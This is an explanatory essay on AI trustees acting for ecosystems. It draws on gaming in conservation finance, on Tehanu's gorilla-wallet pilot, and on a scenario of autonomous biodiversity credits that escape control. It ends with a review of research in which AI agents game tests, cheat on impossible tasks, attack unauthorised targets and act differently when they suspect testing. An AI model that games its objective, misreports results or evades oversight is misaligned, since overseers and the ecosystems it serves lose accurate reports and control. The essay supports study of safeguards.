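# Safeguards from conservation finance for AI trustees of nature

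## AI trustees for ecosystems and the record of conservation payments

An AI trustee is an AI system assigned to act for an ecosystem or species that cannot give it instructions. The idea combines two older practices. In legal guardianship of nature, people speak and decide for a river or forest, a role that an AI system might take on. In conservation finance, governments and companies raise or direct money for nature, often by paying landholders according to measured results. This practice has produced decades of evidence on what happens when someone's reward depends on a measurement of nature, much of it discouraging. Nobody has yet tested an AI trustee under the safeguards that conservation schemes use, so the lessons for AI are inferences from a neighbouring field.

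### Acting for a party that cannot instruct

Whoever acts for a river must work out its interests without hearing from it. The river can't correct a misunderstanding as a lawyer's client can. The law has some practice with silent parties. Sindoni (2026), in *Can the River Debate the Suburb?*, points to estates, which represent the dead, and trusts, which represent the unborn. Those cases are easier because the dead often leave a will and the unborn will presumably want much of what living people want.

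The usual remedy is to appoint a guardian to speak for nature, which *Representing Rights of Nature* (2024), by researchers at the London university SOAS, calls the representative model. In *Who is entitled to speak for nature?*, Gurman and Kieser (2025) put the number of rights-of-nature initiatives at 615, in 57 countries, and compare twelve schemes for representing nature. They start from the philosopher John O'Neill's argument that nature's representatives can only be proxies, whose claim to the role rests on knowing its interests and often also on a special care for it. The same reasoning was once used to justify husbands speaking for wives and masters for servants. Guardians in the twelve schemes usually relied on a mix of knowledge, care and political authority. None of these grounds settles how anyone would know that a representative is pressing nature's interests and not their own,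 a question raised in *Voicing rivers* (2024).

New Zealand has such an office for the Whanganui River. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made the river a legal person, Te Awa Tupua, and created an office, Te Pou Tupua, to act in its name. Two people hold the office. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, a government minister nominates the other, and the nominators jointly appoint both. The holders must act in the river's interests and consistently with four values, including that the river is a single living whole from the mountains to the sea. They have a small advisory group and must report to the iwi and hapū (kin groups within the tribes), and the Auditor-General audits them.

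Their powers are narrower than the term "legal person" might suggest. The Act leaves existing private property rights and rights to water unchanged unless it expressly provides otherwise. The NZ Herald reported that the first practical tests were the removal of power lines over the river and a change to the consent for a cycle bridge. *The limits of legal personhood* (Simon, 2026) argues that the arrangement will remain a "bicultural compromise" until Māori can use it to exercise real authority over their ancestral lands and waters.

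The office's two holders, chosen for their mana (standing), skills, knowledge and experience, must promote and protect the river's "health and well-being". None of the office's listed functions is stated as a quantity, and the holders decide what "health and well-being" means when, for example, someone proposes a bridge.

Several writers propose giving AI this kind of role. Stanford PACS, in *Using AI Voice to Make Collective Decision Making* (2024), suggests that generative AI could act as a proxy for "voiceless" parties such as future generations and the natural environment. The blog post *Empowering the More-Than-Human World Through Deliberation, AI Agents, and Blockchain* proposes AI agents as advocates for animals and ecosystems in governance, and *Biospheric AI* (2024) proposes AI whose ethics centre on the biosphere. The idea has also been piloted, with gorillas as the beneficiaries.

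The British critic Dan McQuillan rejects the whole approach. He was responding to the design studio Superflux, which had imagined an "Ecological Intelligence Agency" that would use AI to make river health legible to policymakers. In remarks that HOLO published in *AI Critic Dan McQuillan Rebuts Proposed Ecological AI* (2023), he said that rivers and communities do not need AI to speak for them, and that "you can't discuss sewage without mentioning privatization and debt". His objection seems stronger against making an AI system a trustee than against letting it advise. An AI system might come to know more about a river than any guardian does, but knowledge is only one of the grounds that Gurman and Kieser found, and political authority has to come from somewhere else.

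The two Whanganui holders could presumably consult an AI system already, but giving it one of their seats would probably require a change in the law. In either role, it needs a trustee objective, meaning the written goal, measures and limits it uses to choose its actions. A language model can work directly from a phrase like "health and well-being". But people need evidence to train it, check its work and decide whether to keep it, and much of that evidence will be measurements.

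In September 2026, more than 150 people met by the river Spree in Berlin to argue for its species, as Becca Warner describes for Atmos in *What Happens When an Otter, a Crab, and a Damselfly Get a Vote?* (2026). Each delegate received an envelope of facts about one species. Warner represented a water moss. A delegate who knew nothing else about mosses could represent the moss only as those facts described it, and an AI trustee would be limited by its data in much the same way.

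### From a measurement to a credit

Conservation finance schemes have paid landholders for estimated environmental gains for decades. A scheme first picks a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. For example, tree cover in satellite images can be a proxy for the carbon in a forest. The scheme then needs a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the project. The landholder receives credits for the difference between the baseline and the observed result, and sells them. Each credit certifies a stated environmental gain.

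A hypothetical forest of 5,000 hectares holds 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. The owner forecasts that without payment, loggers would clear 50 hectares this year. With the project in place, satellite images show 10 hectares cleared.

credits = (baseline clearing − observed clearing) × tonnes per hectare

(50 − 10) × 400 = 16,000 credits

At $10 each, the credits bring in $160,000. An airline buys them and counts them against 16,000 tonnes of its own emissions. This makes them an offset, a gain in one place used to compensate for damage in another.

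Suppose the forecast was wrong, and loggers would have taken only 15 hectares. The payment then saved 5 hectares, or 2,000 tonnes. Additionality, the extent to which a gain would not have happened without the payment, is 2,000 out of 16,000, or 12.5%. If the loggers make up part of their loss by clearing 3 extra hectares of similar forest in the next valley, this displacement, called leakage, cuts the real gain to 800 tonnes. If fire destroys the saved trees in year twelve, the project has failed on permanence, the requirement that a gain last as long as the damage it compensates for. Few schemes require gains to last that long. The required period is 25 years for Australian carbon credits and 30 for England's biodiversity scheme, according to *Five rules for scientifically-credible nature markets* (zu Ermgassen, Swinfield and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers who had evaluated seven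 such markets between them.

Under this formula, adding a hectare to the forecast of forest loss earns 400 credits, the same as leaving one more hectare standing. The owner gives up timber to leave a hectare standing, but raising the forecast may take only an afternoon of a consultant's time.

### Goodhart's law and five ways to game a measure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s. A proxy and a goal ordinarily move together because the same causes drive both. When people are paid for the proxy, they look for ways to change it without affecting the goal. AI researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system scores well by means that defeat the measure's purpose.

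The conservation record suggests five safeguards for AI trustees. The cases below come from zu Ermgassen and colleagues, but the remarks on AI trustees are inference.

1. Worsen the baseline. The agent makes the world without the project look worse, on paper or on the ground. Some carbon markets let sellers propose their own baseline, which gives them a commercial reason to predict disaster. A trustee that forecasts its own river's decline could do likewise, or could let a stretch of bank deteriorate before the first survey.
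2. Choose only favourable cases. An owner who never planned to clear a forest gives up nothing by enrolling it, so he can undercut an owner who would have to give up income. Economists call this adverse selection. A trustee that decides which sites to enrol has the same option.
3. Alter what the sensors record. Moving a camera is the crude version. Timing is subtler: Australia issued a flood of credits for gains in soil carbon that researchers later traced mainly to changes in rainfall. Nobody need have intended that, but a trustee with a good weather forecast could schedule its soil samples to repeat it.
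4. Neglect what is unmeasured. Most species conservation banks in the United States, which sell credits for protecting habitat, count only its area. The area can hold steady while the animals disappear.
5. Influence the judge. Australia's soil credits flowed after the government had relaxed the entry rules in 2021, under pressure from lobbyists. Some standards bodies also have a commercial interest in issuing more credits. A trustee would write reports for its overseers, so it would have a channel to them from its first day.

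An auditor who looks only for false records will miss selective enrolment and neglect entirely, since neither requires one.

### The five rules and how the markets scored

Nature markets bring in about $13 billion a year. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues use evidence on how these markets have performed to derive five rules that a market must satisfy before its credits can represent what they are supposed to.

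| Rule | What a market should do | Where markets fall short |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy correlates with the desired outcome | Measure nature directly, or validate the proxy first | Victoria, in Australia, awards biodiversity gains in advance; sellers report their management work, not whether nature is recovering |
| Gains count as non-additional until evidence shows otherwise | Compare sites with similar land outside the scheme before releasing credits | Schemes to prevent deforestation have mostly paid for forest that nobody would have cleared |
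| The market does not cause offsetting damage elsewhere | Estimate leakage conservatively and deduct it | Most biodiversity offset markets ignore leakage |
| Outsiders can verify the outcomes | Publish site boundaries and the data behind each claim | No public register of biodiversity offsets has enough detail to show whether its scheme met its goals |
| Somebody detects and penalises breaches over the long term | Fine offenders, withdraw bad credits, let third parties sue | American wetland banks release most credits within three years, and the wetlands' condition often declines later |

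None of the large markets they scored met all five. Carbon markets had fewer measurement problems than biodiversity markets, because satellites can detect trees and the link from trees to carbon is well established. The voluntary carbon market did better than the regulated markets on transparency and on measuring outcomes, but its standards bodies cannot make or enforce law. The most consistent evidence of additionality, at least in area, came from American wetland mitigation, where developers who destroy wetland pay for restored or newly built wetland. This work is expensive and visible, so it is less likely to have happened anyway. The lead author writes in *How to make sure the nature credits you buy are real*, a summary for the Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery, that this market now creates nearly as much wetland each year as developers destroy.

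Every evaluation that compared a market with a credible baseline relied on public data and found that the market had not fully met its objectives. For markets that publish too little data to evaluate, the absence of such findings is hardly evidence of success.

Some of the proposed repairs are arithmetic. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues suggest that if only 20% of credited gains are real, administrators can hold back four credits for every one sold, so that each credit sold represents one real gain. Credits held back this way form a buffer pool, though such pools more often cover gains that are later lost. In the invented forest, where 12.5% of credited gains are real, the owner would sell one credit in eight. The repair works only if that percentage doesn't change. An owner who knows the discount in advance can recover the lost income by forecasting 330 hectares of clearing instead of 50, if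 the administrator accepts the figure.

Zu Ermgassen and colleagues ask whether markets fully meet their own objectives. They acknowledge two arguments against holding markets to this standard, but set them aside because they fall outside that question. The first is that nobody would act without a market, so any positive outcome, however small, justifies having one. The second is that even a weak market achieves its gains at a lower cost than the alternatives.

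The disagreement depends largely on what the buyer would have done without the credits. If we ignore leakage and fire, the airline's purchase in the example saved 2,000 tonnes. If the airline would have flown anyway, the sale lowered net emissions by 2,000 tonnes, and the defenders are right about that sale. If the credits let it abandon a plan to cut those 16,000 tonnes, the sale raised net emissions by 14,000 tonnes. This second case is a real possibility because the largest nature markets all sell compensation for damage. "Some good" also seems a low standard for a trustee, whose duty is to the river and not to whoever buys the credits.

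### How far the record carries over to AI

A landholder with a carbon contract and an AI trustee with a written objective both pursue an incomplete goal that somebody else wrote. Each of the five ways to game a measure requires a gap between the measure and its purpose, and an agent with a reason to raise its score, but that agent need not be greedy or human.

Unlike a landholder, an AI trustee need not be motivated by money. It has no timber to sell and no mortgage, so failures that come purely from the profit motive may not recur. But training that rewards a system for its score can give it a tendency to pursue the score even when no money is involved.

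The ability to inspect an AI trustee is a better ground for optimism. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues trace adverse selection to missing information, because the owner knows far better than the buyer what he would have done without the payment. Overseers of an AI trustee can read its logs, run a copy on the same data under a different objective, compare the two and retrain it. They can't test a farmer's decisions this way. They also can't observe what would have happened to the ecosystem without the trustee's actions, so its baseline stays as uncertain as before.

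An AI trustee could find loopholes in a scoring rule faster than a landholder can. A landholder with paid help may find one loophole in several years. A capable optimizer, meaning an agent that can find and carry out high-scoring plans its designers did not foresee, could try thousands of plans against a model of the rule. Copies of it working on other rivers might well find the same loophole in the same week.

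The record of conservation payments is better evidence of which safeguards would fail with AI trustees than of which would work. If a safeguard failed because a proxy measure missed part of the conservation goal, it will probably also fail with an AI that is good at optimizing that measure. An AI trustee might do better in cases where the safeguard failed because landholders wanted money. A safeguard that worked with landholders could still fail with an AI trustee, because a capable optimizer is harder to constrain.

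Conservation schemes have tried six relevant safeguards. Independent monitoring has someone other than the seller do the checking. Forest carbon projects use it, but those under REDD+, the framework for paying to keep tropical forests standing, still issued far too many credits. Payment for results withholds money until the gain appears, and Australian regrowth projects and region-wide forest programmes have tried different forms of it. Permanence rules guard against later loss, and California keeps a reserve of forest credits for this purpose. Under a like-for-like rule, which New South Wales has applied to its offsets, only a gain of the same kind can compensate for a loss, and habitats and species are treated as irreplaceable if no gain could compensate for losing them. Using several indicators together, as England's biodiversity metric does, should make it harder to raise a score by improving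 one number and neglecting the rest. A human veto, which American officials hold over wetland permits, allows a person to refuse a plan however well it scores, but it also gives others a reason to try to influence that person.

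## A trustee for gorillas and self-issuing biodiversity credits

The closest thing to a working AI trustee is a pilot that a start-up called Tehanu ran in August 2024 with one family of mountain gorillas in Rwanda. A language model inferred what the gorillas needed, and local people who met those needs received money from digital wallets assigned to the animals. A person approved the payments. Four researchers at British institutions have since described a biodiversity credit that software would measure, issue and pay out without human approval. Nobody has built one, but two existing credits appear to have two of its three parts.

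### Ledgard's case for interspecies money

Tehanu's founder, Jonathan Ledgard, is a novelist who spent two decades as a foreign correspondent for The Economist. In *Interspecies Money*, his essay from about 2021, he argues that most wild animals have no market value until somebody kills them and sells the parts. He cites estimates that a living forest elephant provides services worth $1.75 million, while its tusks are worth $40,000. But the people who live beside the elephant can sell only the tusks. He proposes letting animals hold money and spend it on their neighbours.

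A new central bank, the Bank for Other Species, would issue a digital currency called the life mark. Each animal or herd would have a "digital twin", an online identity that legally owns the money, and people and software would act as its proxies. Ledgard's example is a Nubian giraffe with the equivalent of $32,000. Its money pays herders to keep their cattle away from a water hole, villagers to plant trees, and a vet. It might also buy a share in a local shop, so that the giraffe's descendants grow richer along with the district. A foundation would write the spending rules, and the bank would build them into the currency so that payments are made automatically.

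Ledgard thinks the economics of biodiversity eventually becomes meaningless, and that the reasons for saving species are ethical and aesthetic. He also argues that AI systems will learn little about wild animals unless somebody funds the data, because developers build what makes money and wild animals have none. The first service an animal would buy is therefore "to be known".

Ledgard and Meijaard (2021) worked out a version for orangutans in which each animal's wallet would receive $1 a day. Conservation spending was already $1.30 a day per wild orangutan. The money in the wallet would pay for tasks such as "observe me over time" and "leave my tree alone". The tree task is open to adverse selection, since a farmer who never meant to fell the tree can collect too.

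Ledgard foresaw some of the gaming. He wrote that a community might hold a rare animal hostage for higher payments, and that the treasury might be open to manipulation and fraud. He expected designers to respond by adjusting the incentives as often as weekly, using game theory. He told sceptics in general that interspecies money would grow only once it had proved effective, but the forest carbon market grew large without that proof.

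His timetable has slipped. He expected tests in 2022–23, a bank before 2024 and large investments from 2025. Gilman and Rusagara (2024), who support the idea, were still arguing in November 2024 that somebody should set up the bank. Brookings republished their op-ed as *Interspecies money is here*.

### From a nose-print to a mobile payment

*What gorillas with digital wallets can teach us about financing nature* (Callesen, 2026) gives the fullest account of the pilot and sets out the steps more clearly than the companies involved have done. Callesen works in communications at the University of Southern Denmark and wrote it as an opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, so it isn't independent reporting.

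The animals were the Kwitonda group in Volcanoes National Park. The group had 19 gorillas, and three more were born during the study, according to *Gorillas with Digital Wallets?* (2025), a page by Adastra, the technology firm that worked on the AI model. Motion-activated cameras, 73 in all, photographed them. Tehanu identified each gorilla by its nose-print, the distinctive pattern on its nose, and combined the images with decades of rangers' observations. Two of the company's leaders told Finextra, a financial technology news site, that it calls this step "Know Your Gorilla". The name plays on the identity checks that banks run on customers. Each identity came with a blockchain-based wallet that already contained Rwandan francs.

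A language model then inferred what the gorillas needed. Callesen describes a custom model trained on several hundred peer-reviewed ecological studies and checked through interviews with rangers, vets and local people. Adastra says Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet processed hundreds of scientific and field datasets through an Amazon service. Several hundred papers are far too few to train a language model from scratch, so both descriptions probably refer to a general-purpose model using a collection of material about gorillas. The model ranked needs such as safety, food and health, and the ranking pointed to tasks such as removing snares, protecting habitat and providing veterinary care.

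If a ranger removed a snare inside the group's range, someone logged and reviewed the action, and a human trustee authorised a payment from the wallet. The money reached the ranger's phone almost at once through MTN, a mobile money service.

Other descriptions leave out the human trustee. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes an "automated pipeline" and the first digital financial transactions by a non-human species. *Startup Uses AI to Give Animals Bank Accounts*, a sceptical ExplorersWeb article by an independent writer, says the AI decides how to spend the money. But Gilman and Rusagara write that Tehanu acted as trustee and used AI to help identify the gorillas' interests. Their account fits Callesen's, and these two are the most specific, so they are probably right. If so, the AI system was an adviser, and the pilot offers little evidence about how such a system would behave if it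 controlled the money.

Even an adviser has influence when the client can't speak. Gilman and Rusagara suggest that the services a gorilla "requests" could include mobile phones and sensors to collect data about it. More data may well help gorillas, but Tehanu's platform also depends on it. This raises the same doubt about whose interests a guardian is pressing. Interviewing rangers and vets is a partial check, at least when they have no stake in which tasks receive funding.

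### Accuracy, money and progress since 2024

Accuracy matters both in recognising the gorilla and in inferring its needs. ExplorersWeb gives a recognition accuracy of 93%, but in the caption to a picture credited to the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany. The institute has its own gorilla tracker at the Berlin Zoo (Schumann, 2025, *AI zoo project protects gorillas*). *GorillaWatch* (Schall, Knöfel and colleagues, 2025) presents the institute's system for recognising western lowland gorillas in the wild, developed with partners that do not include Tehanu. The 93% therefore probably comes from a project other than Tehanu's, on a different kind of gorilla.

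Adastra says the AI identified the gorillas' true priorities "more accurately than scientists" because it lacked human bias. In *Generative AI on AWS*, the firm claims only precision comparable to that of humans. Adastra gives no data for the stronger claim, and it's hard to see what data could support it. The firm compared the model's findings with expert assessments, but if the experts are the standard, the best the model can do is agree with them. Showing that it did better would require a separate measure of what gorillas want, such as their health after people acted on the model's ranking of needs or the experts'. The model also learned about gorillas largely from scientists' papers, so it could easily have picked up their biases.

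The wallets seem to have held modest sums, though neither Callesen nor the vendors give the balances or the number of payments. ExplorersWeb reports that the money came from existing conservation funding, but Tehanu hopes that institutions and companies that affect nature will eventually pay in.

Most accounts cite a much larger number, an estimate of the gorillas' value that nobody has offered to pay. Tehanu, working with Rwanda's finance ministry and development board, valued one mountain gorilla at about $3.55 million. Callesen multiplies this by a population of around 440 to get roughly $1.55 billion, or a tenth of Rwanda's annual GDP. Gilman and Rusagara put the total at nearly $1.4 billion. The estimate combines aesthetic, hedging, impact and economic value, and Callesen presents it as a justification for representing gorillas in the economy.

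Tehanu has announced more than it is known to have carried out. In late 2024 it planned pilots with elephants in rural India and ancient beech trees in Romania, and supporters discussed reaching 100 species by 2030. Its leaders told Finextra that they were also looking at bats and dugongs, and had not decided whether the platform should work with individuals, species or whole landscapes. Ledgard was due to present the pilot's results in a talk in April 2025. According to the notice for the talk, Interspecies Internet's *Money as Memory* (2025), the pilot showed that gorilla-linked wallets can make payments in line with interests inferred by AI. This result concerns software and banking and leaves open whether the gorillas were any better off, which a short trial with about 20 slow-breeding animals could hardly have detected. A year later Callesen still called the project an early-stage proof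 of concept and mentioned no second site.

### Paying for the snare or for the gorilla

Tehanu pays for completed actions, such as removing a snare, and assumes that they will benefit the gorillas. Finextra reports that Tehanu's agents receive their money "when these actions are completed". Callesen, however, introduces the pilot as part of a movement to reward measurable outcomes rather than activities. The outcome in this case would be fewer injured gorillas, or more living ones.

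There are decent reasons to pay rangers per snare removed. A ranger controls whether he removes a snare, but not whether a gorilla catches pneumonia. He also gets paid the same day, which matters to someone with little cash. But he earns nothing in a forest without snares, so the payment gives him no reason to deter poachers and some reason to set snares himself. This incentive is a small-scale version of Ledgard's hostage problem, though no account suggests that anyone in Rwanda acted on it. Additionality is also doubtful, since rangers in a national park were presumably removing snares before the wallets existed.

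An AI trustee scored on completed actions would have a similar incentive. It could rank highest the needs that people can meet cheaply and photograph easily, and the list would look reasonable to anyone who wasn't a gorilla specialist. Removing fifty snares would look better in a report than one long negotiation over a farm boundary, even if the boundary mattered more to the gorillas.

Paying for outcomes would still require a baseline. According to Gilman and Rusagara, Rwanda's gorilla population is already growing by 3% a year, which is about 13 extra gorillas annually in a population of 440. Without a baseline, a scheme that credited each extra gorilla at Tehanu's valuation would issue about $47 million of credits a year for growth that began before the wallets were introduced.

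An earlier trial inspired by Ledgard's idea came closer to paying for outcomes, because payment depended on an animal's presence rather than a completed task. *Empowering Wildlife Guardians* (2023) describes BioPay, which moved money from an animal's account to a local guardian when a model recognised the species in a camera-trap image. The paper acknowledges that a misidentification triggers a payment for an animal nobody saw, and that the sum could be large if the animal is highly valued. A guardian could also put food in front of the camera, which would raise the number of sightings without adding any animals.

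### Credits with no person in the loop

Tehanu's payments went through a human trustee. *Autonomous biodiversity credits on the horizon?* (Millard, Barzin and colleagues, 2026) considers what could happen if a credit scheme had no such trustee. The paper defines an autonomous credit by three components. The first is agentic AI, software that can pursue a goal over many steps on its own, here by collecting biodiversity data. The second is a spatial finance model, which uses satellite data to work out how much a piece of land has gained and what the gain is worth. The third is programmable payment, which releases money once preset conditions are met.

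In their example, a landowner lets natural forest return to a field. When the monitoring system confirms the growth, a program automatically pays the landowner a credit. Nobody visits the field or signs anything. Developers have a commercial reason to want this, because registering a project takes a lot of paperwork, and ecological fieldwork is expensive.

Millard and colleagues searched for self-issuing credits in October 2025 and assessed eight biodiversity schemes and six carbon schemes. None used agentic AI to gather data. Two biodiversity schemes, MERIT and GainForest, appeared to connect remote monitoring to a programmable payment, so they had at least some form of two of the three components. Regen Network, Veritree and Epoch Blue had only the monitoring, and Treegens had only the payment. No carbon scheme had both monitoring and payment, perhaps because years of criticism have made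 carbon developers wary. Developers in other industries are improving agentic AI faster than the other two components, for reasons unrelated to nature. The researchers consider the full design more speculative politically and economically than technologically.

They worry about loss of control, in which people create an AI system and then cannot control it. In their scenario, a government requires companies to buy credits, and the price rises. Developers automate the whole process to cut costs, and the software ends up running on a distributed network of computers, as cryptocurrencies do. Somebody inflates the price, or it swings, as cryptocurrency prices tend to. Landowners respond by turning farmland into forest, and food becomes more expensive. The government now wants to stop the credits, but no single operator can switch them off. In the worst case, officials would have to take public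 satellite data offline to cut off the system's inputs, and everyone else who relies on those data would lose access too.

Millard and colleagues stress that control could fail even if the credit tracks a form of biodiversity that everyone agrees is meaningful. Their concern is therefore distinct from Goodhart's law, though both problems could easily occur together.

The weak point in the argument is demand. If companies buy credits because a law makes them, the government can stop recognising the credits. The software may keep issuing them, but they would be worthless for compliance, and landowners would notice quickly. The scenario is more convincing if speculators or voluntary buyers support the price, since cryptocurrencies have kept their value without any law requiring people to buy them. It's also unclear how much of the danger comes from AI, since a fixed program on a distributed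 network could already be hard to stop. An AI agent would add the ability to react, for instance by finding another data source after officials had closed the first.

### Brakes and protections

Millard and colleagues concede that three features of the real world would slow the process. Plants take years to grow, which may dampen price swings. If restoration displaces farming, farm profits should change in response and help rebalance the credit price. Land also changes hands slowly, under laws that differ between countries. They regard none of these as a guarantee, and they point out that slow land sales would not stop landowners from switching their own land from crops to forest.

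The first one also has a gap, because slow growth restrains the market only if the credit pays for growth that has already happened. An autonomous credit that rewarded expected gains in advance, as Victoria's scheme does, could expand as fast as people could submit forecasts. The restraint also depends on accurate measurement, so it would not work on an agent that had learned to change the satellite reading without changing the forest.

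They propose three protections. First, developers should keep enough control over the software and hardware to cancel a credit's monetary value after release. They could support this by using a second AI system to check the first, monitoring the agent's written reasoning, or building the agent to respond readily to human input. Second, a person should take part in at least one stage of registering or selling the credit, which would make the price less volatile and leave a point for legal intervention. Third, regulators should prohibit outcomes that nobody wants, such as large uniform plantations, and tie the prohibitions to measurable features of the biosphere.

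Developer control is probably the most useful of these safeguards against the scenario Millard and colleagues describe, because the network would never become unstoppable. But it leaves the off switch with a company that may earn money from every credit. The outcome rules look weaker than the paper suggests, because a rule can exclude only the outcomes its drafters thought of, and a measurable prohibition is itself a proxy for the harm it is meant to prevent. Millard and colleagues write that, with such rules built in, we would at least know that a credit will not create perverse outcomes. But if a rule bans single-species plantations above 100 hectares, a capable optimizer can comply by planting many plantations of 99 hectares each.

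### The six safeguards in both designs

Tehanu has disclosed too little for a full assessment, and the autonomous credit is a hypothetical design with several rules still undefined. The table marks a safeguard as undisclosed or unspecified where the published descriptions do not give enough information to assess it.

| Safeguard | Tehanu's pilot | Autonomous credit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent monitoring | Undisclosed: somebody reviewed each action, but it is unclear who employed the reviewer | Absent: the system that measures the gain also issues the credit, even if the satellite images come from outside |
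| Payment for results | Absent: payment follows a completed action | Present: payment follows a measured gain |
| Permanence | Undisclosed | Unspecified |
| Like-for-like rule | Undisclosed, though the pilot does not appear to have sold offsets | Unspecified |
| Several indicators | Undisclosed: the model ranked several needs, but Tehanu has published no scoring rule | Unspecified |
| Human veto | Present: a human trustee authorised payments | Absent by definition |

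The human veto is the only safeguard clearly present in Tehanu's pilot, and it would be harder to exercise carefully as the pilot grew. Patrick McSharry, who leads the company's technical work, told Finextra that having people verify everything without the technology would be an "impact investing nightmare". One trustee can give some thought to payments for a single gorilla family. If Tehanu reached 100 species, and each produced 50 logged actions a day, one trustee working eight hours would have less than six seconds to review each action. The company could hire more trustees, but each hire would reduce the savings that make automation attractive. Gilman and Rusagara acknowledge that someone still has to design a way to select human trustees and guardrails to make them act responsibly.

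## How AI agents behave when a test stands in for the goal

The warning that a capable optimizer would game a trustee's objective is based on some mathematics about optimizing a proxy and on experiments, which were mostly in programming and did not involve managing nature. How often AI agents gamed their tests in these experiments ranged from never to every time. A model's training seems to matter at least as much as its capability.

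In a simple example of reward hacking, researchers trained an AI player on the points in a boat-racing video game, hoping it would learn to race. It learned to circle and collect power-ups instead, because that earned more points than finishing. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) counts this among the early cases in which simple systems found a high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident. He wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI.

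### Agents that can state what the user wanted

The boat's software had no concept of a race, but a language model can usually describe what its user wants. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, describes models that gamed their tests anyway. METR gave OpenAI's o3 two sets of tasks in software and AI research. The model gamed the test in 0.7% of runs on one set. On the other set, where o3 could read the whole scoring function, gaming was more than 43 times as common and happened in every run of one task. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its gaming plans matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time.

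METR then added instructions to a task that o3 gamed in 80% of runs. According to figures Rogero reproduces, o3 still gamed the task in 80% of runs when told "Please do not cheat", in 95% when asked to use the methods the designer probably intended, and in 70% when told that the work would help scientists fight Alzheimer's disease. With 20 runs per wording, chance could explain these differences, but no wording came close to stopping the behaviour.

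People had taken the same tests for pay that rose with their scores, and METR knows of only one who did anything similar. It adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few did so.

### Tests that an honest agent must fail

METR's counts depend on reviewers spotting the gaming, and METR thinks the reviewers may have missed a good deal of it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by building tasks that nobody can pass honestly. They took programming tasks with written descriptions and changed the automatic tests to contradict those descriptions. For example, if the description asks for a function that adds two numbers, a test might expect 2 + 2 to give 5. The agents were told to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that the agent had cheated.

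GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of the impossible tasks built from real software projects, but only 2.9% of those built from short, self-contained problems. It passed 54% in another version of the software tasks, where the tests also contradicted one another.

A trustee could easily face an impossible task. Suppose an agency sets a target for salmon, and a drought leaves the river unable to support that many. The trustee could then reach the target only by reporting a false count. Zhong and colleagues found that simply letting the agent stop and flag the task for a person reduced cheating in some models. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory version fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average rate from 33% to 38%. A trustee's objective should probably let it report that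 a target is out of reach without penalty.

### Shortcuts beside an honest route

Most real tasks have an honest solution, so impossible tasks may overstate how often agents game tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks, such as processing data or analysing logs, that could be completed either honestly or through shortcuts. Gaming rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

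DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, gamed only 0.6% of the time. After that shared training, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Thaman cautions that other parts of their later training differed too. But at all four companies compared, the models that relied more heavily on reinforcement learning gamed more.

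All 13 models also gamed more when Thaman made the tasks harder by requiring more honest work while leaving the same shortcuts available. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. The two Claude models that had not gamed the original tasks reached 1.8% and 1.2%, although increases that small could be due to chance for any single model. When tasks formed a chain, gaming rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent could not check for itself.

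In ecology, honest work is normally slow and its results are hard to check. Bringing back a fish population takes years, and often nobody, not even the trustee, can tell whether it has worked by the time a report is due.

### What brought the rate down

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on cybersecurity problems chosen for extreme difficulty. The testers had left an easier but unauthorised target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in training but had not trained Astra on this kind of trap, so the effect of the training seems to have generalised to a new situation.

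| Change | Agents and tasks | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to cheat (METR) | o3, one research task | 80% | 80% |
| Stricter instructions (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5, short impossible problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5, impossible software tasks | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and flag the task (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5, impossible software tasks | 54% | 9% |
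| Tests and files made harder to exploit (Thaman) | Average of 13 models | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| New model, with cheating penalised in training (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra | 55.4% | 0% |

The rows come from different tasks, so we can't use them to rank the remedies. Better tests look like the safest place to start, because Thaman's changes barely lowered the models' rate of honest success (83.2% before, 82.8% after). He expects the benefit to shrink as models find subtler exploits. Zhong and colleagues cut cheating almost to zero by hiding the tests altogether, but the agents then did worse on ordinary tasks.

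Instructions appear to work better on some recent models than they did on o3. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that on impossible tasks on a computer screen, an instruction not to game the task lowered the rate of gaming from 13.3% to 3.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, but the rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges, where it attacked systems outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly, that fell to 2 of 500. A clear prohibition in a trustee objective may now help a lot, but someone still has to anticipate the behavior it should prohibit.

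One reason to discount Astra's results is that an agent that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. Apollo Research, which also tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being under test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

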